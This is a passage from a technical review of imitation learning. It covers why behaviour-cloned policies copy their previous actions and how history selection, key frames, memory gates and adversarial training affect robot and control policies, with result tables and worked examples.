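| CartPole | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 |
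| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

The previous action made little difference in the first five tasks. Reward fell by 17% in Walker2d and 13% in Ant, but rewards varied so much in both that the drops are hard to interpret. The MountainCar result is the most informative because de Haan and colleagues had reported clear harm in that task. Spencer and colleagues say they got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks when they repeated experiments in which cloning had performed poorly for earlier researchers.

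So a policy that can see its previous action doesn't always copy it. But the policies in the table also saw the full state, including velocities. Spencer and colleagues didn't test partial observations, the setting in which Wen and colleagues found copying in all six of their tasks. A robot that has to infer its velocity from earlier frames needs those frames, and it has less information about the present to use instead of copying its previous action.

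### When the expert knew something the policy doesn't

Spencer and colleagues accept that a clone could fail even with unlimited data if there were a hidden confounder. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this case in *Shaking the foundations*. A demonstrator often knows something that the recording leaves out, such as which drawer contains the key. A model trained on many such recordings learns to treat the demonstrator's actions as clues to that knowledge. If the demonstrator walks straight to the left-hand drawer, the key is probably there.

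This inference is sound while the demonstrator is acting. When the model acts, its own choices enter the history in the same form as the demonstrator's, so it draws the same inference from them. It may have gone to the left-hand drawer at random, but it then predicts as though an informed demonstrator had chosen that drawer. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert always opens the one with the prize. If a model has no information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked.

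A version with a fallible expert shows how the effect builds up. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and an expert who knows where it is picks the correct door 90% of the time, independently on each try. The imitator doesn't know where the prize is and doesn't find out after choosing. It makes its first choice at random and happens to pick left.

If it treats that choice as the expert's, the probability that the prize is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the expert would pick left next is then

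$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The imitator therefore goes left again with probability 0.82. If it does, the two choices together put the probability that the prize is on the left at

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.988$$

and the probability of a third left is $0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1$, or 0.89. Further repetition pushes the figure towards 0.90 and no higher, since even an expert who knows the answer picks the wrong door one time in ten.

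The predictions 0.82 and 0.89 would be correct for someone watching the expert. But the imitator learns nothing about the doors by choosing one itself. If it did not treat its own choices as evidence, its probability of going left would stay at 0.50 no matter how often it had gone left before.

In causal notation, $P(\theta \mid a)$ is the probability of the hidden fact $\theta$ after seeing an informed expert choose action $a$. $P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a))$ is the probability after someone has set the action to $a$ without knowing $\theta$. In the door example, it equals the original $P(\theta)$. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model should condition on its observations as usual but treat its own past actions as interventions, written $\text{do}(a)$. It can then learn about $\theta$ from the results of its actions, but not from having taken them.

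Ortega and colleagues tested whether those results correct the mistake, using a simulated gambling machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chose the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The imitator had an exact model of the machine and the expert but wasn't told which arm was best. It played for twenty rounds.

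When the imitator treated its own choices as the expert's, it settled on the best arm in one of three runs. In another run, it chose a poor arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times. In the third, it chose a different poor arm 14 times. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it tried more arms early on, and in each of the three runs at least four of its last five choices were the best arm.

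Bad results did so little because choosing an arm shifted the odds more than a failure to pay out did. Choosing an arm multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A failure to pay out multiplies them by 0.25/0.75, or one third. An unrewarded choice therefore doubles the odds, so the imitator can have more reason to choose the same arm again after losing.

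This account predicts that copying grows with repetition. An imitator that treats its own choices as the expert's becomes more likely to repeat an action each time it does so, up to a ceiling. By contrast, a policy that leaves its last action with a fixed probability of 0.05 is no more likely to repeat that action after fifty steps than after one. In this account, the amount of copying also depends on how many times an action appears in the context, whereas the traffic-light account needs only the latest action.

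Ortega and colleagues say the bias remains no matter how expressive the model is or how many demonstrations it has seen. In their remedy, the model acts during training, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The model learns from the expert's answer, but its own action stays in the history. The procedure resembles DAgger, but they say its purpose is different. DAgger deals with errors in unfamiliar states, so its advantage shrinks as the model gets closer to predicting the expert perfectly. When the expert knows something hidden from the model, the model needs the expert's answers even then.

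Recordings can't supply those answers. If the model goes right where the recorded expert went left, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. A different recording that begins with a move to the right can't fill the gap, because the key may have been somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues called learning such a policy from recordings alone an open problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) proved a compatible result in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, showing that when contexts are hidden, learning from the policy's own rollouts has an advantage over learning from recordings.

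It is unclear how much of the copying seen in practice this explains. The gambling machine example shows that the error can arise even when the model is otherwise perfect, but it was a calculation with known probabilities, run three times in each condition, and involved no trained network. The delusion also disappears when the observations reveal what the expert knew. At the traffic light, the policy can see the colour, so hidden knowledge isn't needed to explain why it stays stopped. The account fits better where people act on instructions, memories or plans that nobody recorded. It may also apply to retrieved demonstrations, whose actions reflect what someone knew about another scene.

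The hidden factor can also be something the expert is unaware of. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies disturbances that affect the expert's actions for several steps. Suppose a worn steering wheel pulls to the left for two steps. The first pull moves the car left, so at the second step the recording shows a car that is too far left and a wheel still turned left. A clone can learn that a car too far left should steer further left, the opposite of what the driver intended.

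The recorded action is $a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$, where $\pi_E(s_t)$ is what the expert meant to do and the $u$ terms are noise. The term $u_{t-1}$ was also part of the previous action, so it has already altered the state $s_t$. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses one framework for both this case and the case where the expert takes hidden factors into account. Correlated noise can mislead even a policy without history, because it creates a false link between the current state and the current action, which hiding the past would not remove.

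### Histories the demonstrations don't cover

Recent work on robot arms suggests that past actions are only one source of misleading patterns. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem with long histories is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled demonstrators produce only a small fraction of them. Once a robot fumbles a grasp, its history is unlike any in its training data. Long histories push a task towards what Spencer and colleagues call the hard regime.

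Mark and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit password on a grid of buttons whose positions changed every episode. Some digits repeated, so the robot had to keep track of how many buttons it had pressed. They trained a separate classifier to read that number from the policy's internal features. The classifier worked well on demonstrations but much worse on the policy's own rollouts, by a factor of 7.2 for policies trained to predict 10 actions at a time and 2.9 for policies trained to predict 50.

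The longer predictions also raised the success rate when the robot carried out only 10 of the 50 actions before predicting again, so the benefit came from what the policy had learned and not just from sticking to a plan. A plausible reason is that the previous action is a poor guide to what the robot should do 50 steps later, so a policy that has to predict that far ahead gains less by copying. Mark and colleagues report the effect on misleading patterns in general, not on copying specifically.

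Their next experiment is harder to explain by copying alone. They added a training objective that made the network output how many buttons had been pressed, which is information the task requires. The network got better at this on unseen demonstrations, but on its own rollouts, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. If the only problem had been that the network relied on the previous action instead of the count, training it on the count should have helped. Instead, the network seems to have learned to infer the count from details that predicted it only in demonstrations.

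On a real robot that swapped mugs at a coffee machine, extra demonstrations at first made an ordinary policy with history worse. Mark and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of behaviour in the added data. With enough demonstrations, the policy recovered and matched the team's own policies, which see only a few selected key frames from the past. Poor coverage in the training data would explain the recovery better than the initial decline.

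Some failures on the real robot fit several explanations. When moving handfuls of marshmallows to a bowl, the policy with history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after it had already succeeded. Mark and colleagues describe this as replaying demonstrations regardless of what the cameras showed. The policy wasn't simply repeating its last action, because a grasp and a drop are different movements. Poor coverage could explain the failures, since the demonstrations may contain few failed grasps. They could also arise because the demonstrator knew something the policy didn't. A person moves to the bowl after feeling or seeing that the grasp has worked, so the robot's movement towards the bowl may act as evidence that it is holding something.

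To save computing time, researchers often train a policy's image encoder on short histories and then freeze it. Mark and colleagues found that this substantially worsened policies with long histories. Researchers who see the drop in performance might wrongly blame it on copying.

### Telling the causes apart

The explanations predict different results for two experiments an engineer could run. One is to add more demonstrations of the same kind. The other is to keep the current scene the same and lengthen the run of identical actions before it.

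| Proposed cause | More demonstrations of the same kind | A longer run of identical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated actions that the history reveals | Helps once the policy predicts better from the scene than by copying | No effect if the policy uses only the last action |
| Feedback with limited data or an unsuitable network | Cures the copying if the network can represent the expert's policy | No effect if the chance of leaving the action is fixed |
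| Hidden knowledge | Doesn't cure the copying | Strengthens the copying, up to a ceiling |
| Histories that the demonstrations don't cover | Helps eventually | Makes behaviour less reliable once the run exceeds any in the data, though not always more repetitive |

The second experiment needs a comparison with the expert, because a car that has waited a long time at a junction may be in a queue, where the expert might also be slower to move. The result would favour the hidden-knowledge account only if the policy's tendency to stay stopped grew faster with waiting time than the expert's.

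Existing results don't support one cause for every case. De Haan and colleagues found that more demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks but not in others, at least up to the amounts they tried. The causes can reinforce one another. A policy might learn to copy because actions are correlated, get stuck because its own action becomes the next input, and then reach a history so unlike the demonstrations that it can't recover.

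None of the accounts fully explains why a network learns to copy when a better policy is available. When a reviewer asked in 2020 why past actions should be easier to infer than the next one, Wen and colleagues answered that why some shortcuts are easier to learn than correct solutions remained an open problem. Low training error can't be the whole reason for copying. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, policies with and without the previous action as an input both reached almost zero error, so the network could have done as well without copying.

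Copying may depend less on whether the history contains the previous action than on how easily the network can read it. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues gave even their comparison policies two successive frames, from which a network might have worked out the last action, and those policies played well with enough data. Drawing the action on the screen as a symbol made them worse. Wen and colleagues saw no copying in Pong with plain histories.

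## Choosing the demonstrations and the history a policy sees

An engineer can weaken some of these causes before training starts by choosing which recorded steps to keep and what the policy receives as input. But discarding steps can remove examples where waiting was the correct action, and limiting the input can hide a past event that determines what to do now.

### Idle steps and inertia

Recordings contain long stretches in which the demonstrator does nothing. Codevilla and colleagues traced the inertia problem in simulated driving to these stretches, because a policy that receives the car's speed learns to associate zero speed with no throttle.

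A small calculation shows how strongly idle steps can pull. Suppose a driver waits at a light for 399 frames and pulls away on the next, when the light turns green. Suppose the policy's vision recognises every green light but mistakes red for green in 1% of frames. When the light looks green to the policy, the probability that the driver is pulling away is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 399 \times 0.01} = 0.20$$

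A policy that takes the most probable action therefore stays where it is, even though its vision is fairly good.

Codevilla and colleagues kept the idle steps and changed the network. They added an output that had to predict the car's speed from the camera image alone, though the policy still received the real speed when it chose its steering and throttle. This was meant to make the image features carry cues about how fast a car should be going, such as an empty road ahead, so that the policy would depend less on the speed reading. The extra output helped but didn't eliminate inertia. More hours of driving data could increase the share of failures due to inertia, because most of the new hours showed the same ordinary driving.

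Removing the speed reading is a simpler remedy, but in Wen and colleagues' 2021 tests, single-frame policies completed far fewer drives without it.

### Deleting idle steps

Other teams changed the data instead. In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a policy to play the video game Minecraft from recordings of people. The players were idle, with no key presses or mouse input, in about 35% of frames, but early policies were idle far more often, sometimes in over 95% of frames. Deleting idle frames from the training data generally made the policies craft useful items more often. In one comparison, deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than deleting every idle frame, though the team deleted every idle frame for its later models.

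Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) did the same for *OpenVLA*, a robot policy built on a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text). Before fine-tuning it on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they removed every step in which the arm barely moved and the gripper didn't change. They found that without removing these steps, the policy learned to imitate them and could freeze indefinitely.

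OpenVLA received one image at a time, so it had no history to copy, but it could still freeze. Doing nothing leaves the scene unchanged, so the next image looks like the last, and a policy that always takes its most probable action will do nothing again. Removing idle steps from the training data can fix this kind of freezing, but removing past frames can't.

The same traffic light shows what filtering can cost. If an engineer deletes most of the wait and leaves nine red frames for each green one, the probability that the driver is pulling away when the light looks green becomes

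$$\frac{1}{1 + 9 \times 0.01} = 0.92$$

The policy now sets off on green. But a real wait still lasts 399 frames, and the policy still misclassifies red as green in 1% of them, so it would try to pull away about four times during each red light. The idle frames had kept the car still when the policy misread the light.

Sometimes the task itself requires a pause. In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to lift a cube, hold it still for two seconds and put it back in the right bin. A policy without history had no record of how long it had been waiting, so it held the cube in the air until time ran out. A history of 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, was enough to end the pause. Deleting the idle steps from the demonstrations might also have ended it, but the policy would have had no examples of the required wait.

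Filtering also distorts timing for any policy that takes a history as input. Two neighbouring frames in the filtered data may be seconds apart in the original recording, while frames in a rollout arrive at a steady rate. A more careful filter would delete pauses unrelated to the scene, such as an operator's delay before starting, and keep those where the demonstrator was waiting for something.

### Leaving past actions out of the input

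Past actions are the obvious input to remove. Schmied, Adler and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Large Recurrent Action Model*. Their data contained 894 million steps from 432 simulated tasks in six collections. Atari and Procgen consist of video games with discrete actions, while Meta-World, DMControl, Composuite and Mimicgen involve continuous control, mostly of robot arms. The largest models had 206 million parameters.

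The main comparison trained a Decision Transformer with and without past actions, using contexts of 1 to 50 steps. This model predicts the next action from past states and rewards and from a target for the total reward still to come. With past actions, the average normalised score stayed near 0.3 at every context length. Without them, it rose from about 0.3 with one step to 0.7 with 50. A recurrent model, which carries a running summary of the past from step to step, also improved with longer contexts when it received no past actions, from 0.4 to 0.8. Each transformer result comes from a single training run, but the 0.4 gap at 50 steps is large.

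The harm was clearest in Meta-World and DMControl, where any context longer than one step lowered the score if it included past actions. Actions change smoothly in these collections, with a mean squared difference between successive actions of 0.08 in Meta-World and 0.2 in DMControl. In Composuite the difference was 2.1, and longer contexts tended to help even when they included past actions. Mimicgen had the smoothest actions, at 0.015, but it is a weak test because every model did poorly on it.

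The results for discrete actions are less clear. Schmied and colleagues state in the main text that removing past actions made no difference in these tasks, but they report in the appendix that final scores on Atari and Procgen were considerably worse with past actions than without. Longer contexts still tended to help. Including past actions may therefore harm policies for games.

Schmied and colleagues attribute the harm to the copycat problem, but they inferred copying from the smoothness of the actions and the models' overconfidence rather than measuring it. Such overconfidence is especially damaging when the first few actions are poor. An action predictability test on the two sets of models would have been more direct. Schmied and colleagues also trained their models to aim for a target reward, unlike plain behaviour cloning. They repeated their comparison of network designs without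 that target and found similar trends, but did not report repeating the test of past actions.

Removing past actions doesn't always remove the information they carry. The policies that Wen and colleagues tested in 2020 received only joint positions, but still copied past actions in all six tasks. The models of Schmied and colleagues also kept their past states, from which a network could often have worked out the last action, yet longer contexts helped them. One difference is that most of their tasks reveal the full state at each step, so the models had a good alternative to copying. It may also be harder to infer an action from two states than to read it from the input. Leaving out past actions is an easy first step, but the policy still needs a test for copying afterwards.

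Some tasks do require a memory of past actions. In one task from Gao and colleagues, a robot pushes a cube with unknown friction towards a target six times. To choose the next push, it has to know how hard it pushed before and where the cube stopped. They therefore kept past actions in the input but added noise to them. At each step of refining an action, their diffusion policy receives the past actions with noise one level lower than the noise in the action it is refining. They report that without this added noise, the policy relied too much on exact past actions, which differ between rollouts and demonstrations.

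Past readings of the arm's position can cause similar trouble. In two of Gao and colleagues' real-robot tasks, an ordinary diffusion policy with a long history failed every trial when that history included these readings. They then limited its history to past images. They attributed the failures to noise in the real readings, which took the policy outside its training data, and did not claim that it was copying.

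### Hiding the past at random

A compromise is to show the policy its past in only some training examples. In ChauffeurNet, Bansal and colleagues hid the car's earlier positions in half of the examples, leaving only the current one. In those examples, the network had to predict the driver's motion from the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles. Every version of the network in their main comparison was trained this way, so the results don't show how much hiding the positions contributed.

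In later comparisons, history dropout did poorly with high-dimensional histories, probably because past motion is harder to hide on its own in them. ChauffeurNet received past motion as a separate, simple input, so engineers could hide it without hiding anything else. In a stack of camera frames, the pixels that reveal the car's motion may also show a pedestrian who has since disappeared behind a van. Hiding whole frames removes both, and if only some frames are hidden, the policy may still be able to infer the last action from the rest.

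Dropout also doesn't discourage copying when the history is present. In the traffic-light example, copying had a 1% error rate and looking at the light had a 3% error rate. A network that copies when the history is present and looks at the light when it is dropped would average 2% during training, which is still lower than the 3% from always looking. In a rollout the history is always present, so this network would copy at every step.

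### Key frames chosen by a vision-language model

Recent robot policies select particular moments from the past instead of hiding it at random. Mark and colleagues built BPP (Big Picture Policies) on the view that policies given long histories fail mainly because demonstrations cover so few of the possible histories.

1. An engineer writes a yes-or-no question about an event that matters, such as whether the robot's hand has just picked up a mug.
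2. Once a second, a vision-language model answers the question from the current wrist-camera images and the previous ones.
3. The first yes after a no marks a key frame.
4. The policy receives the current observation and the key frames found so far.

An attempt with three fumbled grasps can then produce the same key frames as an attempt with a clean grasp, so the policy's input stays familiar after a mistake. Because the vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, takes three to five seconds to answer, Mark and colleagues withheld each key frame during training until three seconds after its event.

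They tested the system on a two-armed robot. In Drawer Search, the robot looks for keys in six drawers. In Marshmallows, it moves exactly two handfuls to a bowl and then presses a button. In Mug Replacement, it swaps the mug in a coffee machine for another. In Stacking Puzzle, it takes apart a stack of three pieces and rebuilds it in the original order. One comparison policy used past-token prediction, a training method from Torne and colleagues in which the policy also predicts its past actions.

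| Task | Key frames | History with past-token prediction | Ordinary history | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | 65% | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Mug Replacement | 60% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Drawer Search | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Stacking Puzzle (average completion) | 56% | 52% | 21% | 6.5% |

Mark and colleagues describe the result as nearly 70% better than the best alternative. This is a relative gain, from an average of 31.8% to 53.6%. The averages mix success rates with partial scores from Stacking Puzzle, where key frames and past-token prediction each led to only two complete solutions in 18 attempts. In Drawer Search, the 33.3% success rate is six successes in 18 attempts. The advantage of key frames is clearest in Marshmallows and Mug Replacement.

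Policies with ordinary history did worse than policies with no history in Drawer Search and Marshmallows, although both tasks require memory. The policies without history repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer because a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the robot has searched it. This repetition could easily be mistaken for copying, but these policies had no history to copy, so removing history would be the wrong response.

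Most remaining failures of the key-frame policies came from gaps in the demonstrations. For example, no demonstration showed keys being dropped inside a drawer. The vision-language model also sometimes miscounted an empty-handed drop as a handful of marshmallows, so the robot pressed the button too early. Choosing the key frame perfectly raised success in Mug Replacement from 60% to 70%.

Mark and colleagues didn't measure copying. They used classifiers to read the state of the task from each policy's features. In rollouts, accuracy fell sharply for ordinary history and past-token prediction, but not for key frames, which supports their account of coverage. Key frames could also reduce copying as a side effect, because with a delay of at least three seconds, the selected images reveal little about what the robot did a moment ago. Comparing the system with one that also received the most recent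 frames would show whether this matters.

### Gates that open when memory is needed

BPP requires someone to write questions for each task. Gao and colleagues instead trained a small network, the memory gate, to predict from the current image and arm position whether the policy needs its history. When the gate predicts that history isn't needed, the policy acts on the current observation alone.

1. Train one policy with history and another without it on part of the demonstrations.
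2. Measure both policies' errors at each step of the held-out demonstrations.
3. Label a step as needing memory if the error without history is more than ten times the error with it.
4. Train the gate to predict these labels.
5. Fix the gate and train a new policy with it on all the demonstrations.

When the gate was trained together with the policy, it tended to stay open because history lowers training error. A penalty on opening the gate could force it shut even in tasks that needed memory, and no single penalty worked well for every task.

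The labels still depend on held-out error, which copying can lower. The tenfold threshold gives some protection. In the traffic-light example, copying cuts the error only threefold, from 3% to 1%, so the gate would stay shut. But if actions were so smooth that copying cut the error more than tenfold, the gate would open where the policy should rely on the scene.

Gao and colleagues report that the gated policy's average success rate on their own six memory tasks was 30.1% higher than that of policies with long histories. On five tasks from another memory benchmark, MIKASA-Robo, they report a gain of 26.6% over MemoryVLA, a larger robot model with a memory bank. They also tested three manipulation tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark in which the current observation is enough. An ordinary diffusion policy did significantly worse on these tasks with a history of 120 steps than with 16 steps or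 none. The gate stayed closed almost throughout, and the gated policy remained competitive with the policy that had no history.

An ordinary diffusion policy with a long history sometimes did well, and it succeeded every time in a task where the robot had to remember the colour of a bin. In a harder task, a real robot had to slide an object so that it stopped between two lines. It didn't know the friction in advance, but it could adjust its speed over three attempts. Without history, the policy always slid the object at a medium speed and succeeded in 5% of episodes. With a long history of images, it changed speed after the first attempt but couldn't hold the new speed, and it succeeded in 20%.

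The system also adds noise to past actions and reads history through a separate part of the network, so the gain doesn't come from the gate alone. For a real-world cup-flipping task, Gao and colleagues left the gate permanently open because the policy already performed well without training one. In the pushing task, preparing the gate took 15.6 GPU-hours, on top of 31.2 for the final policy. They recommend training without a gate first and adding one only if the policy shows clear signs of overfitting. They didn't measure copying, so the results show that the policies used memory better, but not whether they copied less.

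### Training a compact memory

A vision-language model that takes seconds to answer is poorly suited to a robot that has to react quickly. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such models only during training. One model marks the frames in which important events occur, and another points to the objects that matter in them. Together they produce a small set of image patches for each moment, showing what to remember and what to watch now. A memory network then learns to compress the whole history into a short list of numbers from which a second network can reconstruct those patches. When the robot acts, the policy receives the last few of these summaries and the arm's recent positions.

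They tested the method on three simulated tasks and one real one. In simulation, the robot had to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl where each cube became invisible, open the drawer in which another robot had hidden a cube, and keep a bar level while lifting it, after learning its balance point from a first attempt. The real robot had to divide two or four cubes equally between two boxes too tall for the camera to see into.

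Dashora and colleagues' compact-memory policy succeeded in 91.5% of trials on average, compared with 66.8% for a policy that received key frames. They built the key-frame policy themselves, modelling it on Mark and colleagues' BPP, so the result doesn't show how their method compares with BPP as published. The compact-memory policy took about 49 milliseconds to plan its next actions, compared with about 200 for the key-frame policy and 41 for a policy with almost no history.

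Dashora and colleagues sorted the failures in simulation into errors of memory, such as opening the wrong drawer, and errors of control, such as missing its handle. In the drawer and bar tasks, every failure of the key-frame policy was an error of control. The policy sometimes froze while opening the drawer, which might have been copying, but the two categories don't distinguish copying from other errors of control.

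Another experiment suggests that these policies were sensitive to which frame they received. Dashora and colleagues gave a key-frame policy perfectly timed frames in both training and testing, and it still failed sometimes. Shifting the training frames by moderate random amounts improved it, while larger shifts made it worse. Engineers who use key frames should therefore vary the timing of those frames moderately in training.

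### Full histories, more data and larger models

A policy can use its whole history successfully in some tasks. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses each camera or depth observation and the robot's own position into one vector, then passes the vectors in order through a recurrent network. The policy's earlier commands are not a separate input. On RMBench, a benchmark of tasks in which the robot must remember how far it has got, *Chronos* succeeded in 73.6% of trials. π0.5, a robot model about ten times larger that used only the present observation, scored 62.4 percentage points lower, and Mem-0, a large model with its own memory, scored 22.8 points lower.

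These results show that a full history need not ruin a policy. They don't show that it is better than selected frames, because the comparison was with π0.5, which lacked the information the tasks required. *Chronos* also generates actions in a new way, predicting accelerations that make its movements smoother, which may account for part of the difference.

More demonstrations can also make selection less important. In Mug Replacement, the ordinary history policy of Mark and colleagues caught up with the key-frame policy, but only with more than the 200 demonstrations used in the main comparison. But in a simple simulation by Dashora and colleagues, more data didn't close the gap. An agent saw once, at a random moment, whether its goal was to the left or the right, and had to go there later. With full history, the agent succeeded less often when the delay was longer, and its success rate seemed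 to level off as they added demonstrations.

Yue and colleagues studied the effect of scale in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*. In a toy problem, they found that more training data and deeper networks together made policies rely more on the true causes of the expert's actions. They then trained game-playing models with up to 1.2 billion parameters and found a similar trend as model size and training time increased.

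This evidence supports a narrower claim than the title. The toy problem covers only some kinds of causal reasoning, and a policy can rely more on the right causes overall while still repeating its last action at the few steps where it should change. An action predictability test at each model size and a count of late reactions in rollouts would show whether copying declines as models grow. Video games also supply far more demonstrations than most robot projects can collect.

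Other results suggest that larger datasets and models don't reliably correct a poor choice of data or inputs. In driving experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, more hours of similar data could make inertia worse. A 206-million-parameter transformer trained by Schmied and colleagues gained nothing from a longer context with past actions, even though its training data contained 894 million steps. More data seems most likely to help when it contains more moments when the demonstrator changes action, because copying the previous action is wrong at those moments.

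### Which history to use

The results support starting with the smallest input that could work. Moving down this list makes sense only when rollouts show a failure that the missing information would explain, such as a policy searching the same drawer twice.

1. **No history**, if the current observation is enough to choose the action. To check, look for moments in the demonstrations that look the same but lead to different actions. If only speed is missing, a direct speed reading may be enough, but check for inertia.
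2. **A short history of observations only**, if the policy needs to know how things are moving or what has just gone out of view. Leave out past actions at first. Restore them, with noise, if the robot has to learn from the results of its own earlier attempts.
3. **Selected frames**, if success depends on a few events that happened long ago and that someone can describe in advance. This suits projects with only a few hundred demonstrations. If the robot can't wait several seconds for a vision-language model, train a compact memory instead.
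4. **Full history**, if the important events are too numerous or too hard to describe, and there are enough demonstrations to cover the mistakes the policy will make. Keep it only if it beats a shorter or selected history in rollouts, since a lower error on recordings may come from copying.

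## Training methods that discourage copying

Some policies need a history that also reveals their last action. A car without a speed reading, for example, has to judge its speed from earlier frames. In these cases, engineers can keep the history but change how the policy learns from it. Most methods either reduce the benefit of copying during training or remove the information that copying requires. A newer method trains robot policies to keep more information about their past actions, on the view that some policies use too little of it.

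### Removing the previous action with an adversary

In 2020, Wen and colleagues split the policy into two networks. An encoder $E$ turns the observation history into a list of numbers, the representation $e_t$, and a decoder $F$ turns $e_t$ into an action. The decoder can copy the previous action if $e_t$ contains it. To discourage this, a third network, the adversary $D$, learns to recover the previous action from $e_t$, while the encoder learns to make that recovery fail.

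Successive actions are usually the same, so removing all information about the previous action from the representation would also remove information needed to predict the next one. Wen and colleagues addressed this by giving the adversary the expert's next action as an extra input, which makes it a target-conditioned adversary. The encoder then can't improve its objective by removing information that the next action already reveals.

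Suppose braking and accelerating are equally likely overall, and each persists to the next step 90% of the time. Without other information, the uncertainty about the previous action is 1 bit. For an observer who knows the next action, it is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

| What the representation contains | Uncertainty left for an unconditioned adversary | Uncertainty left for a conditioned adversary |
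|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 bit | 0.47 bits |
| The correct next action only | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| The next and previous actions | 0 | 0 |

When the representation contains only the correct next action, an unconditioned adversary's uncertainty about the previous action falls by 0.53 bits, so training would penalise the encoder for keeping information the policy needs. A conditioned adversary already receives the next action as input, so its uncertainty stays at 0.47 bits and training does not penalise the encoder. Training penalises the encoder only when the representation also reveals the previous action.

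If actions persist 99% of the time, as at the traffic light, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so a conditioned adversary has little to penalise even when the policy copies outright. Smoother demonstrations may therefore require a heavier penalty.

Wen and colleagues added an information bottleneck, which makes it costly for the encoder to pass on any detail, whether or not it concerns the previous action. The encoder produces a mean $\mu_{e_t}$ and a spread, and the decoder receives a random sample from that distribution. The full objective is

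$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t), a_t)\big] + \lambda\, KL\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_{e_t}, a_t), a_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning error. The second is the bottleneck penalty, which grows as the encoder's distribution $p_E$ departs from a standard normal distribution that carries no information about the scene. The third contains the adversary's error in predicting the previous action $a_{t-1}$. Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises the objective by lowering this error, and the encoder minimises the objective by raising it. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ weight the two penalties.

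Adversarial training needs some care. Wen and colleagues found that it helped to use different learning rates for the three networks and to add noise to the representation while training the adversary. Once training ends, the policy runs without the adversary.

They tested the method on the six MuJoCo tasks, with joint positions from two successive steps as input, and trained five policies for each variant.

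| Task | Plain cloning with history | Bottleneck only | Unconditioned adversary and bottleneck | Conditioned adversary only | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 683 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 962 | 1,310 | 929 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,260 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 1,970 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
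| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 607 | 696 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −55 | −57 | −54 | −10 |

The full method got higher rewards than plain cloning in every task, though in Humanoid it still reached only 14% of the expert's reward. In HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method, so the adversary doesn't explain all of the improvement. Conditioning the adversary made a large difference in Hopper, but in Walker2d the unconditioned adversary did about as well as the full method, and rewards for both varied by around 300 between training runs.

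In Hopper, the policy trained with the conditioned adversary but no bottleneck earned more than twice the reward of plain cloning, even though its held-out error was about ten times as large (9.48 × 10⁻³ versus 0.89 × 10⁻³). Training with an unconditioned adversary raised the error further, to 14.62 × 10⁻³, which fits the idea that this adversary removes information the policy needs.

The method reduced copying. In Hopper, a separate network recovered the previous action no better from the representation and the next action together than from the next action alone. The policies' actions also became less predictable in all six tasks. The prediction error rose from 0.46 to 3.07 in Walker2d, above the expert's 2.47, and from 0.32 to 2.99 in Reacher, above the expert's 1.46 (each task has its own scale). The policies in these two tasks still earned far less than their experts, but any further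 gain would probably have to come from something other than removing past actions.

Wen and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the improvement in experiments with images was "not significant yet". In their 2021 study, they retuned the adversary for images and gave it larger networks. The policy trained with it completed 35.7% of simulated drives, compared with 33.0% for plain cloning with history. When the policy saw HalfCheetah through a camera, training with the adversary reduced the reward from 615 to 270. Chuang and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of adversarial training on large, complex inputs.

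### Giving more weight to changes of action

Keyframe weighting, the method that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves the network alone and changes how much each recorded step counts.

1. Train a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone.
2. Measure its squared error at each step of the demonstrations. If the dataset is small, use steps left out of its training.
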